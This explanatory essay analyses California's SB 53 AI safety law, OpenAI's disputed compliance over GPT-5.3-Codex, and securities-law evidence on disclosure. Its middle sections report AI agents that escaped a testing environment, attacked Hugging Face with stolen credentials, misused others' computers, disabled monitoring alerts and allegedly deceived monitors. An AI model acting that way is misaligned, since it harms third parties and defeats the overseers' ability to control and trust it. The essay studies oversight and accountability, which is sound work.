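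SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, so an employee of a developer that sells shares may have more reason to report to the SEC than to the state. Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of the cases for which they could identify a source. The share was much higher in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers.

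Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about what covered employees have reported. It will give the public its first official indication of whether employees are using SB 53's whistleblower protections.

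## How have California's rules been used since January 2026?

The two best-known disputes over California's rules involve OpenAI, and neither has led to a known penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over a hack by its AI agents. He accused the company of misleading the public, but the laws named in the complaint's caption are much older than SB 53.

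### The disputed row in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence the model was this capable but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links that label to a set of safeguards. SB 53 has made that framework binding since January, so the meaning of one row in a table became a legal question. In shortened form, the row reads:

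| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. | Cyberattacks become far more numerous. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment. |

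OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. According to Fortune (2026), the misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that The Midas Project argued that the High label was enough to require these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. It had already given this reading in a note near the end of the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

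### Which reading fits the text?

The table's layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The heading of the right-hand column calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that each one addresses a risk in the middle column. Safeguards against misuse address the danger of more cyberattacks, and safeguards against misalignment address the danger of a model escaping control, which OpenAI describes as arising together with long-range autonomy.

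But the watchdog's reading fits the text better. OpenAI says the table lists safeguards "for those thresholds", and the threshold in this row concerns only cyber capability. The right-hand column limits the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a second condition, the obvious place to add it was there. In another of the framework's tables, long-range autonomy has its own row, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any tracked area. The disputed entry would add little if both tables applied only to models with both abilities.

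Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before it released the model. OpenAI could have done this easily, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a court decided that OpenAI's note changed the framework rather than explained it, a promise to fix the wording in a future version would not meet that requirement.

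SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret an ambiguous framework. A court might borrow a rule from contract law, section 1654 of California's Civil Code, which resolves any remaining uncertainty against the party that caused it. OpenAI's private intent would then count for little. A framework isn't a contract, but the reason for the rule applies at least as well, because the company writes the framework alone and the public can't ask it to clarify a phrase before relying on it.

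The state would also have to prove that OpenAI's internal use of the model was "large-scale", because the disputed safeguards apply to internal use, not to the public release that drew the criticism. OpenAI wrote that it had a large-scale system monitoring all internal use of Codex through its standard software, which suggests the state could prove this.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

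Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, its assessment of the model also had to be correct. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. One outside result supports the company's assessment. The security laboratory Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks.

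Other results in the system card support the critics. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

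OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It applied cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, but it withheld misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. A court deciding whether OpenAI had been reasonable would probably want to know why it handled the two uncertainties in opposite ways.

There was less dispute about whether OpenAI had the safeguards. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop an action while the model was carrying it out. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. It therefore came close to conceding that it lacked safeguards the framework may have required.

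### Was OpenAI's account of its compliance misleading?

The allegation so far concerns the duty to comply, but the false-statement rule is also relevant because of how OpenAI described its compliance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses the Midas Project's tracking to contrast two passages in the system card. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High capability. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might appear to fall short of the framework.

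The introduction is a weak basis for a false-statement claim. Read alone, it suggests that OpenAI had put every safeguard for that level in place, but a court would probably read the card as a whole, including the later note that disclosed what the introduction left out. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI had repeated the introduction's sentence in an advertisement or blog post without the note.

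The false-statement rule might also apply to the company's reply to the allegation. The spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". This is an opinion, but under the reasoning in *Omnicare* it implies that the company had a sound basis for its confidence. If OpenAI's lawyers had warned that its reading of the framework would probably fail, the sentence would be misleading. If they had studied the wording and honestly supported that reading, the good-faith exception might protect the statement even if a court later disagreed.

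The best evidence would be documents from before the model existed, such as drafts of the 2025 table, which might show that its writers always meant autonomy to be a condition. If someone first proposed that reading after the model had reached the High threshold, the words "recently realized" would look much more suspicious.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. Under the general one-year limit on suits for statutory penalties, the state might have until about February 5, 2027, to seek an SB 53 penalty for a false statement in the card, if a court counted from the card's publication on February 5, 2026.

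### From the intrusion to the lawsuit

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards while training and testing models, so it relied on the testing environment and monitoring to contain these models. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

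The February dispute resurfaced almost immediately. Fortune reported on July 25 that some experts were asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was tightening its sandboxes and preparing another version of its framework.

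Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. He already had some formal influence over the company's security practices. In 2025 he cleared its restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

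On September 30, Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta accuses it of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He described what the company handed over as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

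Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. In a newsletter six days later, he wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state's claims are still allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response would be due no earlier than December 16.

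### Which safety assurances does the state call misleading?

In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the California Attorney General attributes four kinds of assurance to OpenAI:

- it ran experimental testing sessions under strict control and with constant oversight;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from breaking out and doing real damage;
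- it used appropriate safeguards throughout development.

Those paragraphs paraphrase OpenAI's assurances without quoting or dating them. The exact words will matter because "appropriate safeguards" is close to puffery, while "constant oversight" is a factual claim.

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. For example, it allegedly never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Boone also reports an allegation that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

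The signs of escape in the weeks before the attack are better evidence for the state than the July escape or the October disclosure. If OpenAI's staff saw that agents were already using other companies' computers, the company could not honestly keep assuring the public that its sandboxes were secure. The July escape proves that a sandbox failed, but a company can honestly describe a sandbox as secure and later discover a flaw in it. The October disclosure reveals little about what OpenAI knew before July.

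OpenAI could point out that it had disclosed in February, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, that its asynchronous monitoring did not protect against harm. This is only a partial answer, because that passage was about internal use of models such as Codex, and the July attack came from experimental models under evaluation. Most people who heard that OpenAI tested its models under constant oversight would also not have read the passage, which is on page 29 of the system card.

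OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also listed steps OpenAI had taken since the attack, such as publishing technical reports. These points could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do, but they don't address whether its earlier assurances were true. His comments came in an email to a reporter on the day of the lawsuit and were not a full legal defense.

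### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53, and neither do the accounts of the suit by Boone, by Johnson, and by Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire. That is the maximum under the UCL, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

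The caption doesn't show whether the case involves SB 53. The state could cite a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice under the UCL without seeking SB 53's own penalty, and the caption would be the same. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit that approach.

### Why might the state have chosen older laws?

Bonta does not explain his choice of law in the statements that Lecher quotes. The most obvious reason is the remedies. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, but SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The UCL allows an injunction, and nuisance law lets a court order a defendant to remove a danger to the public. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), for example, the California Court of Appeal largely upheld an order that three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the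 paint knowing it was dangerous.

Larger fines are a less convincing reason. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one UCL violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. If it counted the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire reports the same way, the maximum would be about $88 million, but OpenAI would surely contest that method. The UCL's remedies explain why Bonta used the UCL, but since the state could have sued under both laws, they don't explain why he seems to have left out SB 53's penalty.

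The definition of catastrophic risk may help explain the omission. A claim under paragraph (A) of the false-statement rule would invite a long argument about whether assurances on sandboxes concerned catastrophic risk. The state would have a good reply, because OpenAI wrote that its framework addresses "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A statement about safeguards against harm on that scale is plainly about catastrophic risk. The state could avoid much of this argument by using paragraph (B), which covers compliance with the framework.

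The good-faith exception would also have given OpenAI a defense that it lacks against a UCL claim of fraudulent practices, but it might not have helped much. OpenAI would probably have had to prove that its assurances were honest and reasonable, and it could hardly have done so without producing the monitoring records and incident reports that Bonta says it is withholding.

Those missing records may be a better explanation. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework or lied about following it, the state needs to know what the company did internally. The parties might also disagree about what the framework requires, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the UCL, the state can win by showing that a public statement was likely to deceive people, and the nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies, which is harder to prove.

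The dates of OpenAI's statements could also matter. A statement made in 2024 or 2025 can't violate SB 53, but the state can use it under the UCL, which allows four years to bring a claim.

Remedies and ease of proof seem the most likely reasons. The state's lawyers may also have preferred laws that courts have interpreted for decades to one whose main terms no court has defined. Bonta may have been thinking this way from the start. According to Shopifreaks, he mentioned consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law when he opened the investigation, but did not separately list SB 53.

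### Did SB 53 cover the intrusion?

California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho. Politico went further and reported that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

The narrower conclusion is probably right. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage was far below $1 billion. One could perhaps still have argued that the category for models that deceive their own developer applied. Bonta's complaint, as quoted by Boone, alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If that happened during the July attack, the state's own allegation is hard to reconcile with the view that there was nothing to report.

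The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because even if OpenAI had no incident to report, it could have broken SB 53 by failing to do the monitoring that its framework promised, or by falsely claiming to do it.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 21, about a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while they are still being trained or evaluated. It proposed that the law cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

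A rule like this would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to break into its servers. The duty to monitor would be at least as important as a wider definition of an incident, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not discover this one by itself.

Under the proposal, a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped and used another company's computers to run its own calculations without touching confidential information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents were misusing other parties' resources in the weeks before the attack. As Constantin describes it, the request concerns monitoring and security, not the false-statement rule. If the legislature added the new kind of incident but didn't change the definition of catastrophic risk, a developer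 could still argue that its claims about sandboxes concerned ordinary computer security.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the request. Fortune (2026) noted that safeguards of this kind can be expensive, and OpenAI said its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work". Once a company has paid for such work, a law that makes its competitors do the same costs it relatively little. The proposal could still have merit, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's.

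No amendment appears to have followed so far. OpenAI made its request ten days before the August 31 deadline for passing most bills, and California's constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a final vote. The new legislature convenes on December 7, 2026, and could take up the proposal then.

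## How does liability for false statements change what companies disclose?

Liability for false statements gives a company a reason to be vague. "We test our models rigorously" is much harder to disprove than "We ran 40 safety tests and the model failed two", which anyone with the developer's test logs could check. Liability also gives readers a reason to believe precise claims, because a company could lose money for making a false one. The size of each effect depends on how often the company makes mistakes, how often anyone discovers them, and how much the company gains when people believe it.

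### Two ways to describe the same practice

Suppose a large developer wants to mention a safety test, test X, in its system card. It could write "We run test X before every internal deployment" or "We take appropriate steps before internal deployment." The company deployed new models internally ten times last year, and each time there was a 1% chance that a rushed team skipped the test without telling the people who write the card. The chance that at least one team skipped it, making the precise statement false, is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

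Suppose also that the state has a 20% chance of discovering a false sentence, that the good-faith defense then fails half the time, and that a court imposes California's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine for the precise sentence is:

10% × 20% × 50% × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A bank wants to buy from a developer that tests its models, and its business is worth $100,000 to a developer that convinces it. Writing the precise sentence therefore leaves the developer $90,000 better off on average. Writing "appropriate steps" carries almost no risk but doesn't win the bank's business.

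A competitor that never runs test X could publish the same precise sentence, but its odds would be much worse:

| | Developer that nearly always runs the test | Competitor that never runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sentence is false | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the state discovers a false sentence | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the good-faith defense fails | 50% | 100% |
| Expected fine | $10,000 | $200,000 |
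| Value of being believed | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average result of making the claim | $90,000 gain | $100,000 loss |

The competitor is better off writing "appropriate steps". If the bank understands this, it can trust the precise sentence without inspecting anyone's logs.

These figures are invented, and different ones would change the result. If the bank's business were worth $5 million, the competitor would gain $4.8 million on average by lying, and the bank would have little reason to trust either company. Only a fine above $25 million would change that, because the state catches one lie in five. If being believed were worth only $5,000, even the honest company would choose the phrase "appropriate steps".

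Besides any fine, a company might spend $2 million on lawyers' fees and staff time responding to an investigation, even if its good-faith defense succeeds. The honest company has a 2% chance of being investigated, which adds $40,000 to its expected cost and brings the total to $50,000. Most of the pressure on this company to be vague comes from the cost of defending itself, which the good-faith exception does little to reduce.

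### When the sentence is also a promise

If the developer puts the precise sentence in its framework, the duty to comply applies as well. The developer breaks that duty when a team skips the test, and good faith is no defense. The expected fine is 10% × 20% × $1 million, or $20,000, which is twice the expected fine for the false statement.

The difference is larger for a company that keeps careful records. If those records mean its good-faith defense would fail only 10% of the time, its expected fine falls to $2,000 under the false-statement rule but stays at $20,000 under the duty to comply unless its teams also skip fewer tests.

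A company can also check a statement about the past before publishing it. If the logs show that a team skipped test X once, the company can accurately write in the system card, "We ran test X before nine of our ten internal deployments." A framework covers what the company will do next year, when a new team may be in a hurry. If that team skips a test the framework requires, disclosing the omission won't undo the breach.

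The duty to comply therefore probably encourages vagueness more than the false-statement rule does. Lawyers reviewing a framework have good reason to replace "every" with "appropriate". The duty also makes a precise promise more valuable, because readers know the company can't quietly ignore it, but this encourages precision only if someone rewards the company for the promise.

Developers can also choose wording between these extremes. A developer could promise in its framework to "aim to run test X before every internal deployment and publish the number of times we did not". It can keep this promise even if a team skips a test, and readers learn much more from it than from a promise to take "appropriate steps".

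### Does the threat of a fine make claims more believable?

According to *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law* (Badawi and Baker, 2026), early economic theories of securities law held that precise, verifiable disclosure helps companies raise money more cheaply because investors know more. Later work recognized that the threat of liability can lead companies to publish vaguer information that is harder to disprove.

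The case for liability is that a careless developer could otherwise publish the same claims as a careful one without penalty. When false statements are penalized, readers can learn something even from vague ones. A developer that runs a particular test has a reason to say so, and a customer may suspect that a developer offering only "appropriate steps" doesn't run it.

Critics can reply that liability for false statements deters false claims but not empty ones. In the example, the competitor replaces its lie with a reassuring sentence that nobody can disprove, but it still doesn't test its models or admit that it never has. Many readers won't notice the omission. Even an expert who does can't be sure what it means, because an honest company might also be vague to protect a trade secret.

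The critics are right that the rule barely affects empty assurances. It still helps anyone who compares system cards and knows which statements a company could be penalized for. Officials, researchers and large customers fit that description better than the public does.

### Is silence safest?

When Newsom signed SB 53, a commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the false-statement rule discourages AI companies from talking about catastrophic risk. Another commenter pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that good faith would be hard to disprove in court. The first commenter replied that saying nothing in interviews or blog posts was "probably even safer", and thought the problem would be worse for views that contradict prevailing opinion, comparing it to public discussion of COVID-19.

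tlevin, who wrote the summary, replied that this would be a problem if the rule stood alone, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't stay silent there. The commenter answered that the incentive remains wherever speech is voluntary, such as on podcasts. They eventually agreed that they had been discussing different questions. The commenter meant that the rule creates an incentive for silence, while tlevin meant that its overall effect is good as long as companies have to say something detailed.

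Securities law supports the commenter's point about voluntary speech. Langevoort (2019), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, writes that courts find no fraud-based duty to disclose a risk until a company has said enough to put that kind of risk "in play". A developer that publishes nothing voluntary about its sandboxes has told no half-truth about them, but if it writes a frank blog post about one sandbox escape, a lawyer may later ask why the post left out two others.

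The rule is less likely to discourage warnings than claims about safeguards. Suppose a chief executive says on a podcast, "I think there is a 10% chance that models like ours will cause a catastrophe." A sincere opinion about an uncertain future would be very hard to prove false, and the attorney general would have little reason to sue a company for sounding too worried. Claiming that the company's safeguards would prevent the catastrophe carries much more legal risk. If companies say less about how well their safeguards work because they haven't checked, the public loses little.

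The larger loss would be voluntary technical detail, such as an account of how a safeguard failed and how engineers fixed it. Researchers at other companies learn from such accounts, but the company that publishes one may gain little. Another commenter on the forum observed that AI companies already had an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That incentive makes it harder to attribute any silence to the rule, but it also means a small added risk of liability could stop a company from publishing a post it was already reluctant to publish.

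### What happened when investors' lawsuits became harder

SB 53 is too new to show which effect is larger, but researchers have studied several changes in investors' ability to sue over misleading statements. An early one was the 1995 safe harbor, which protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 companies that made computer hardware, software or drugs. After the law passed, more of these companies published forecasts of their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, which suggests that the law caused it rather than a general change in these industries.

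The forecasts also became more precise. An earlier version of the research covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Newswise (1998) reported that managers had begun to give more detail, such as narrower ranges of expected earnings, especially at computer and software companies. The researchers found that the new forecasts were no more optimistic or inaccurate than the old ones, although critics of the law had predicted widespread over-optimism.

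These results support the view that liability makes companies cautious. They apply most directly to developers' predictions, such as how many dangerous requests a filter will block next year, because SB 53 has no safe harbor specifically for predictions.

A later natural experiment suggested the opposite. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states unexpectedly made investors' lawsuits harder to bring by requiring investors to allege facts showing that a company had been "deliberately reckless". Investors elsewhere had to show only recklessness. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues used this ruling and two other legal changes to study how the threat of a lawsuit affects earnings forecasts.

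The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study that compared 467 companies in the western states with 467 similar companies elsewhere, from four years before the ruling to four years after it. The number of class actions fell 50% more in the western states than in the rest of the country. Before the ruling, the two groups had published about the same number of forecasts. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5.

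When the U.S. Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007, the western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again. Nevada companies published fewer forecasts after a 2001 state law reduced their risk of being sued. The number of forecasts rose and fell with the threat of lawsuits, so an unrelated trend is an unlikely explanation.

Houston and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. This makes sense because investors often sue over bad news that a company kept to itself. A manager may prevent a lawsuit by warning investors early, and has less reason to warn them when a lawsuit is unlikely.

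But Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found the opposite for another kind of lawsuit. They studied state laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its managers or directors. After states adopted these laws, companies published more earnings forecasts and voluntary reports, and wrote longer discussions of their business in annual reports.

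These findings may be compatible because companies can protect themselves from suits over concealed bad news by disclosing it, but from suits over their own statements by saying less. SB 53's false-statement rule mostly creates the second kind of risk, because silence alone probably doesn't violate it. The early warnings that Houston and colleagues observed are therefore a poor guide to the effects of the rule by itself. SB 53 relies on its publication and incident-reporting duties to make companies disclose bad news, and those duties don't cover everything a company knows.

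### Fewer forecasts but more numbers

Wang (2020), in *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, examined the writing in American companies' annual reports, rather than the number of forecasts, before and after the same 1999 ruling. Once lawsuits became harder to bring, the western companies' reports contained more numbers and less descriptive text than those of companies elsewhere. The writing was also easier to read, and its tone reflected the companies' performance more closely. Financial analysts' forecasts about these companies became more accurate.

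*Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2025) also found that the ruling affected readability. Annual reports were generally getting harder to read in those years, but readability fell less in the western states, especially at companies prone to lawsuits. This was partly because these companies wrote fewer negative statements about the future, particularly about risks. They apparently felt less need to include so many warnings.

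The ruling therefore seems to have led western companies to make fewer forecasts but to use more numbers and plainer language when reporting past results. This suggests that a stronger threat of liability could lead AI developers to add more warnings without adding more useful detail. For example, a system card might grow from 80 pages to 120 while giving fewer test scores.

However, Wang cites two other studies that found companies manipulated their earnings more after the ruling, so some of the extra numbers may have been precise but misleading. A law that encouraged AI developers to publish more test scores would have the same problem unless someone could check how the developers ran the tests.

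### Warnings that companies had to write

The requirement to publish frameworks and risk summaries has a rough counterpart in securities law. Since 2005 the SEC has required most public companies to describe their main risks in a section of the annual report called "Risk Factors". Before that, companies often wrote such warnings voluntarily because doing so helped them qualify for the 1995 safe harbor.

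*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compared the annual reports of 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. The high-risk companies wrote longer and more readable warnings and changed them more from year to year. The median length of their warnings grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At the low-risk companies, the median never exceeded 600 words until the SEC's requirement took effect, then rose sharply.

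To measure copying, Nelson and Pritchard counted how many three-word phrases two texts shared. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and warnings from unrelated companies typically scored about 0.01 or 0.02. Even companies at high risk of being sued mostly reused old text. Their warnings typically scored 0.61 against their own from the previous year, compared with 0.77 at low-risk companies.

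After 2005, the two groups' warnings became more alike because the low-risk companies improved theirs. This supports tlevin's argument that a duty to publish can lead companies to disclose information that the threat of a lawsuit alone doesn't. Most companies would never have expected to need that information as a legal defense.

Nelson and Pritchard found that companies facing more risk of being sued wrote clearer warnings, which seems to contradict Wang's finding that reports were clearer after that risk fell. Wang's method isolates cause and effect better, because a court ruling changed the risk without changing the companies. But Wang measured whole annual reports, and the effect on the risk section could be different, since judges have refused to protect companies whose warnings were too cryptic for an ordinary investor to understand.

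Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risk warnings the SEC requires can also serve as the "meaningful cautionary language" that the safe harbor calls for. According to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of them worked, companies that had previously avoided disclosing their risks published more statements about the future once disclosure became mandatory. Managers felt safer making predictions because the required warnings protected them.

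California and New York require developers to describe their risks but offer no safe harbor in return. Adding one might encourage developers to disclose more predictions, though it could also protect insincere ones.

### Do readers reward precision?

A company will accept the risk of making a precise claim only if it gets something in return. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how investors respond to precise warnings. They used software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in each company's risk section, then divided the total by the number of words. By this measure, a warning that a company's China business depends on Microsoft is more specific than a warning that a region depends on one supplier.

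The study's main sample contained 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. On average, about five words in every 100 were specific. Share prices moved more in the three days around a report's publication if its risk section was more specific, which suggests that investors learned something from it. But the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of about 4%.

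Hope and colleagues also studied 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had estimated the highest and lowest prices a share might reach. A wide range should mean that the price is hard to predict, but this held only for companies with very specific risk sections, so precise warnings seem to have helped the analysts judge risk. In experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific wording made people more willing to invest when it explained what might cause a problem, which suggests that the subject of the detail matters too.

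Companies with more trade secrets to protect wrote vaguer warnings. This suggests that AI developers would be vague even if they did not fear a fine, because a detailed account of a dangerous-capability test may reveal how a company trains its models.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Badawi and Baker, who trained a language model to sort sentences into facts and opinions and applied it to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021. For example, the model classified "Some open source software mimics the features and functionality of our products" as a fact. They counted sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions because courts generally treat them that way.

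When companies put more facts in their risk sections, their share prices rose relative to the market over the following weeks, but investors were more likely to sue them in the following years. Companies that switched to more opinions had lower share prices and fewer lawsuits. The developer in the example of test X faces the same choice between facts and opinions, and the finding suggests that readers reward companies for exposing themselves to liability.

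Badawi and Baker's second test is harder to interpret. They studied 2,229 prospectuses for initial public offerings from 2011 to 2024. In 2015, the *Omnicare* decision made it easier in some courts to sue over opinions. The number of opinions rose afterward, though one might have expected it to fall if companies had used opinions mainly to avoid liability. New shares also became slightly more underpriced, meaning they sold for less than the market would pay on the first day. Badawi and Baker attribute most of this change to how investors valued opinions rather than to how many opinions companies wrote. At a minimum, making vague statements riskier didn't push companies into stating facts.

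### Do courts reward boilerplate?

Congress said that boilerplate warnings should not qualify for the 1995 safe harbor, and the SEC tells companies to avoid them. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) tests whether judges and SEC staff follow this guidance. The figures here come from the paper's 2018 draft.

One study covered rulings in 144 investor lawsuits in which a judge decided whether a company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor. Judges were less likely to reject vague warnings. They rejected warnings that were less specific than three-quarters of the sample 13.7% less often than warnings that were more specific than three-quarters of it. Judges were also 7.6% less likely to reject longer warnings, given a similar difference in length. One judge who approved of Motorola's warnings mentioned that they ran to more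 than eight pages.

The likely reason is that a broad warning covers more possible problems. "Our suppliers may fail us" covers a fire, a strike and a bankruptcy, while a warning about fires covers only the fire. Judges also compare a company's wording with wording that earlier courts accepted, which encourages companies to copy the accepted wording.

SEC staff were slightly less likely to send a letter criticizing the risk section of an annual report when its wording was more like that of other companies in the same industry. The difference was only about 0.5% across 33,725 reports. Cazier and colleagues read 200 of these letters and found that the staff asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only seven.

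As the draft acknowledges, these correlations don't prove that vague wording caused the better results. The vague warnings may have been better in other ways. The lawsuit sample contains only companies that investors had already sued, so it can't show whether boilerplate helps a company avoid a lawsuit. *Textual Disclosure in SEC Filings and Litigation Risk* suggests it may not, because longer and harder-to-read filings are associated with more lawsuits.

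The law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* calls it well settled that warnings that would fit any company don't provide enough protection in court. A warning that something "may" happen can also mislead if it has already happened. Investors made that argument against Facebook, which had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case without resolving the question, and courts remain divided, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (2025).

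The same argument would apply under SB 53. If two models have escaped their sandboxes and the developer writes "Our sandboxes may not contain every model," the statement is vague but probably still a half-truth.

Cazier and colleagues' findings suggest that if the attorneys general enforcing the AI laws question only the frameworks that look different from the others, developers will learn to copy each other. Attorneys general could discourage copying by asking why a company's description of its tests contains no numbers.

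### Where the comparison with securities law fails

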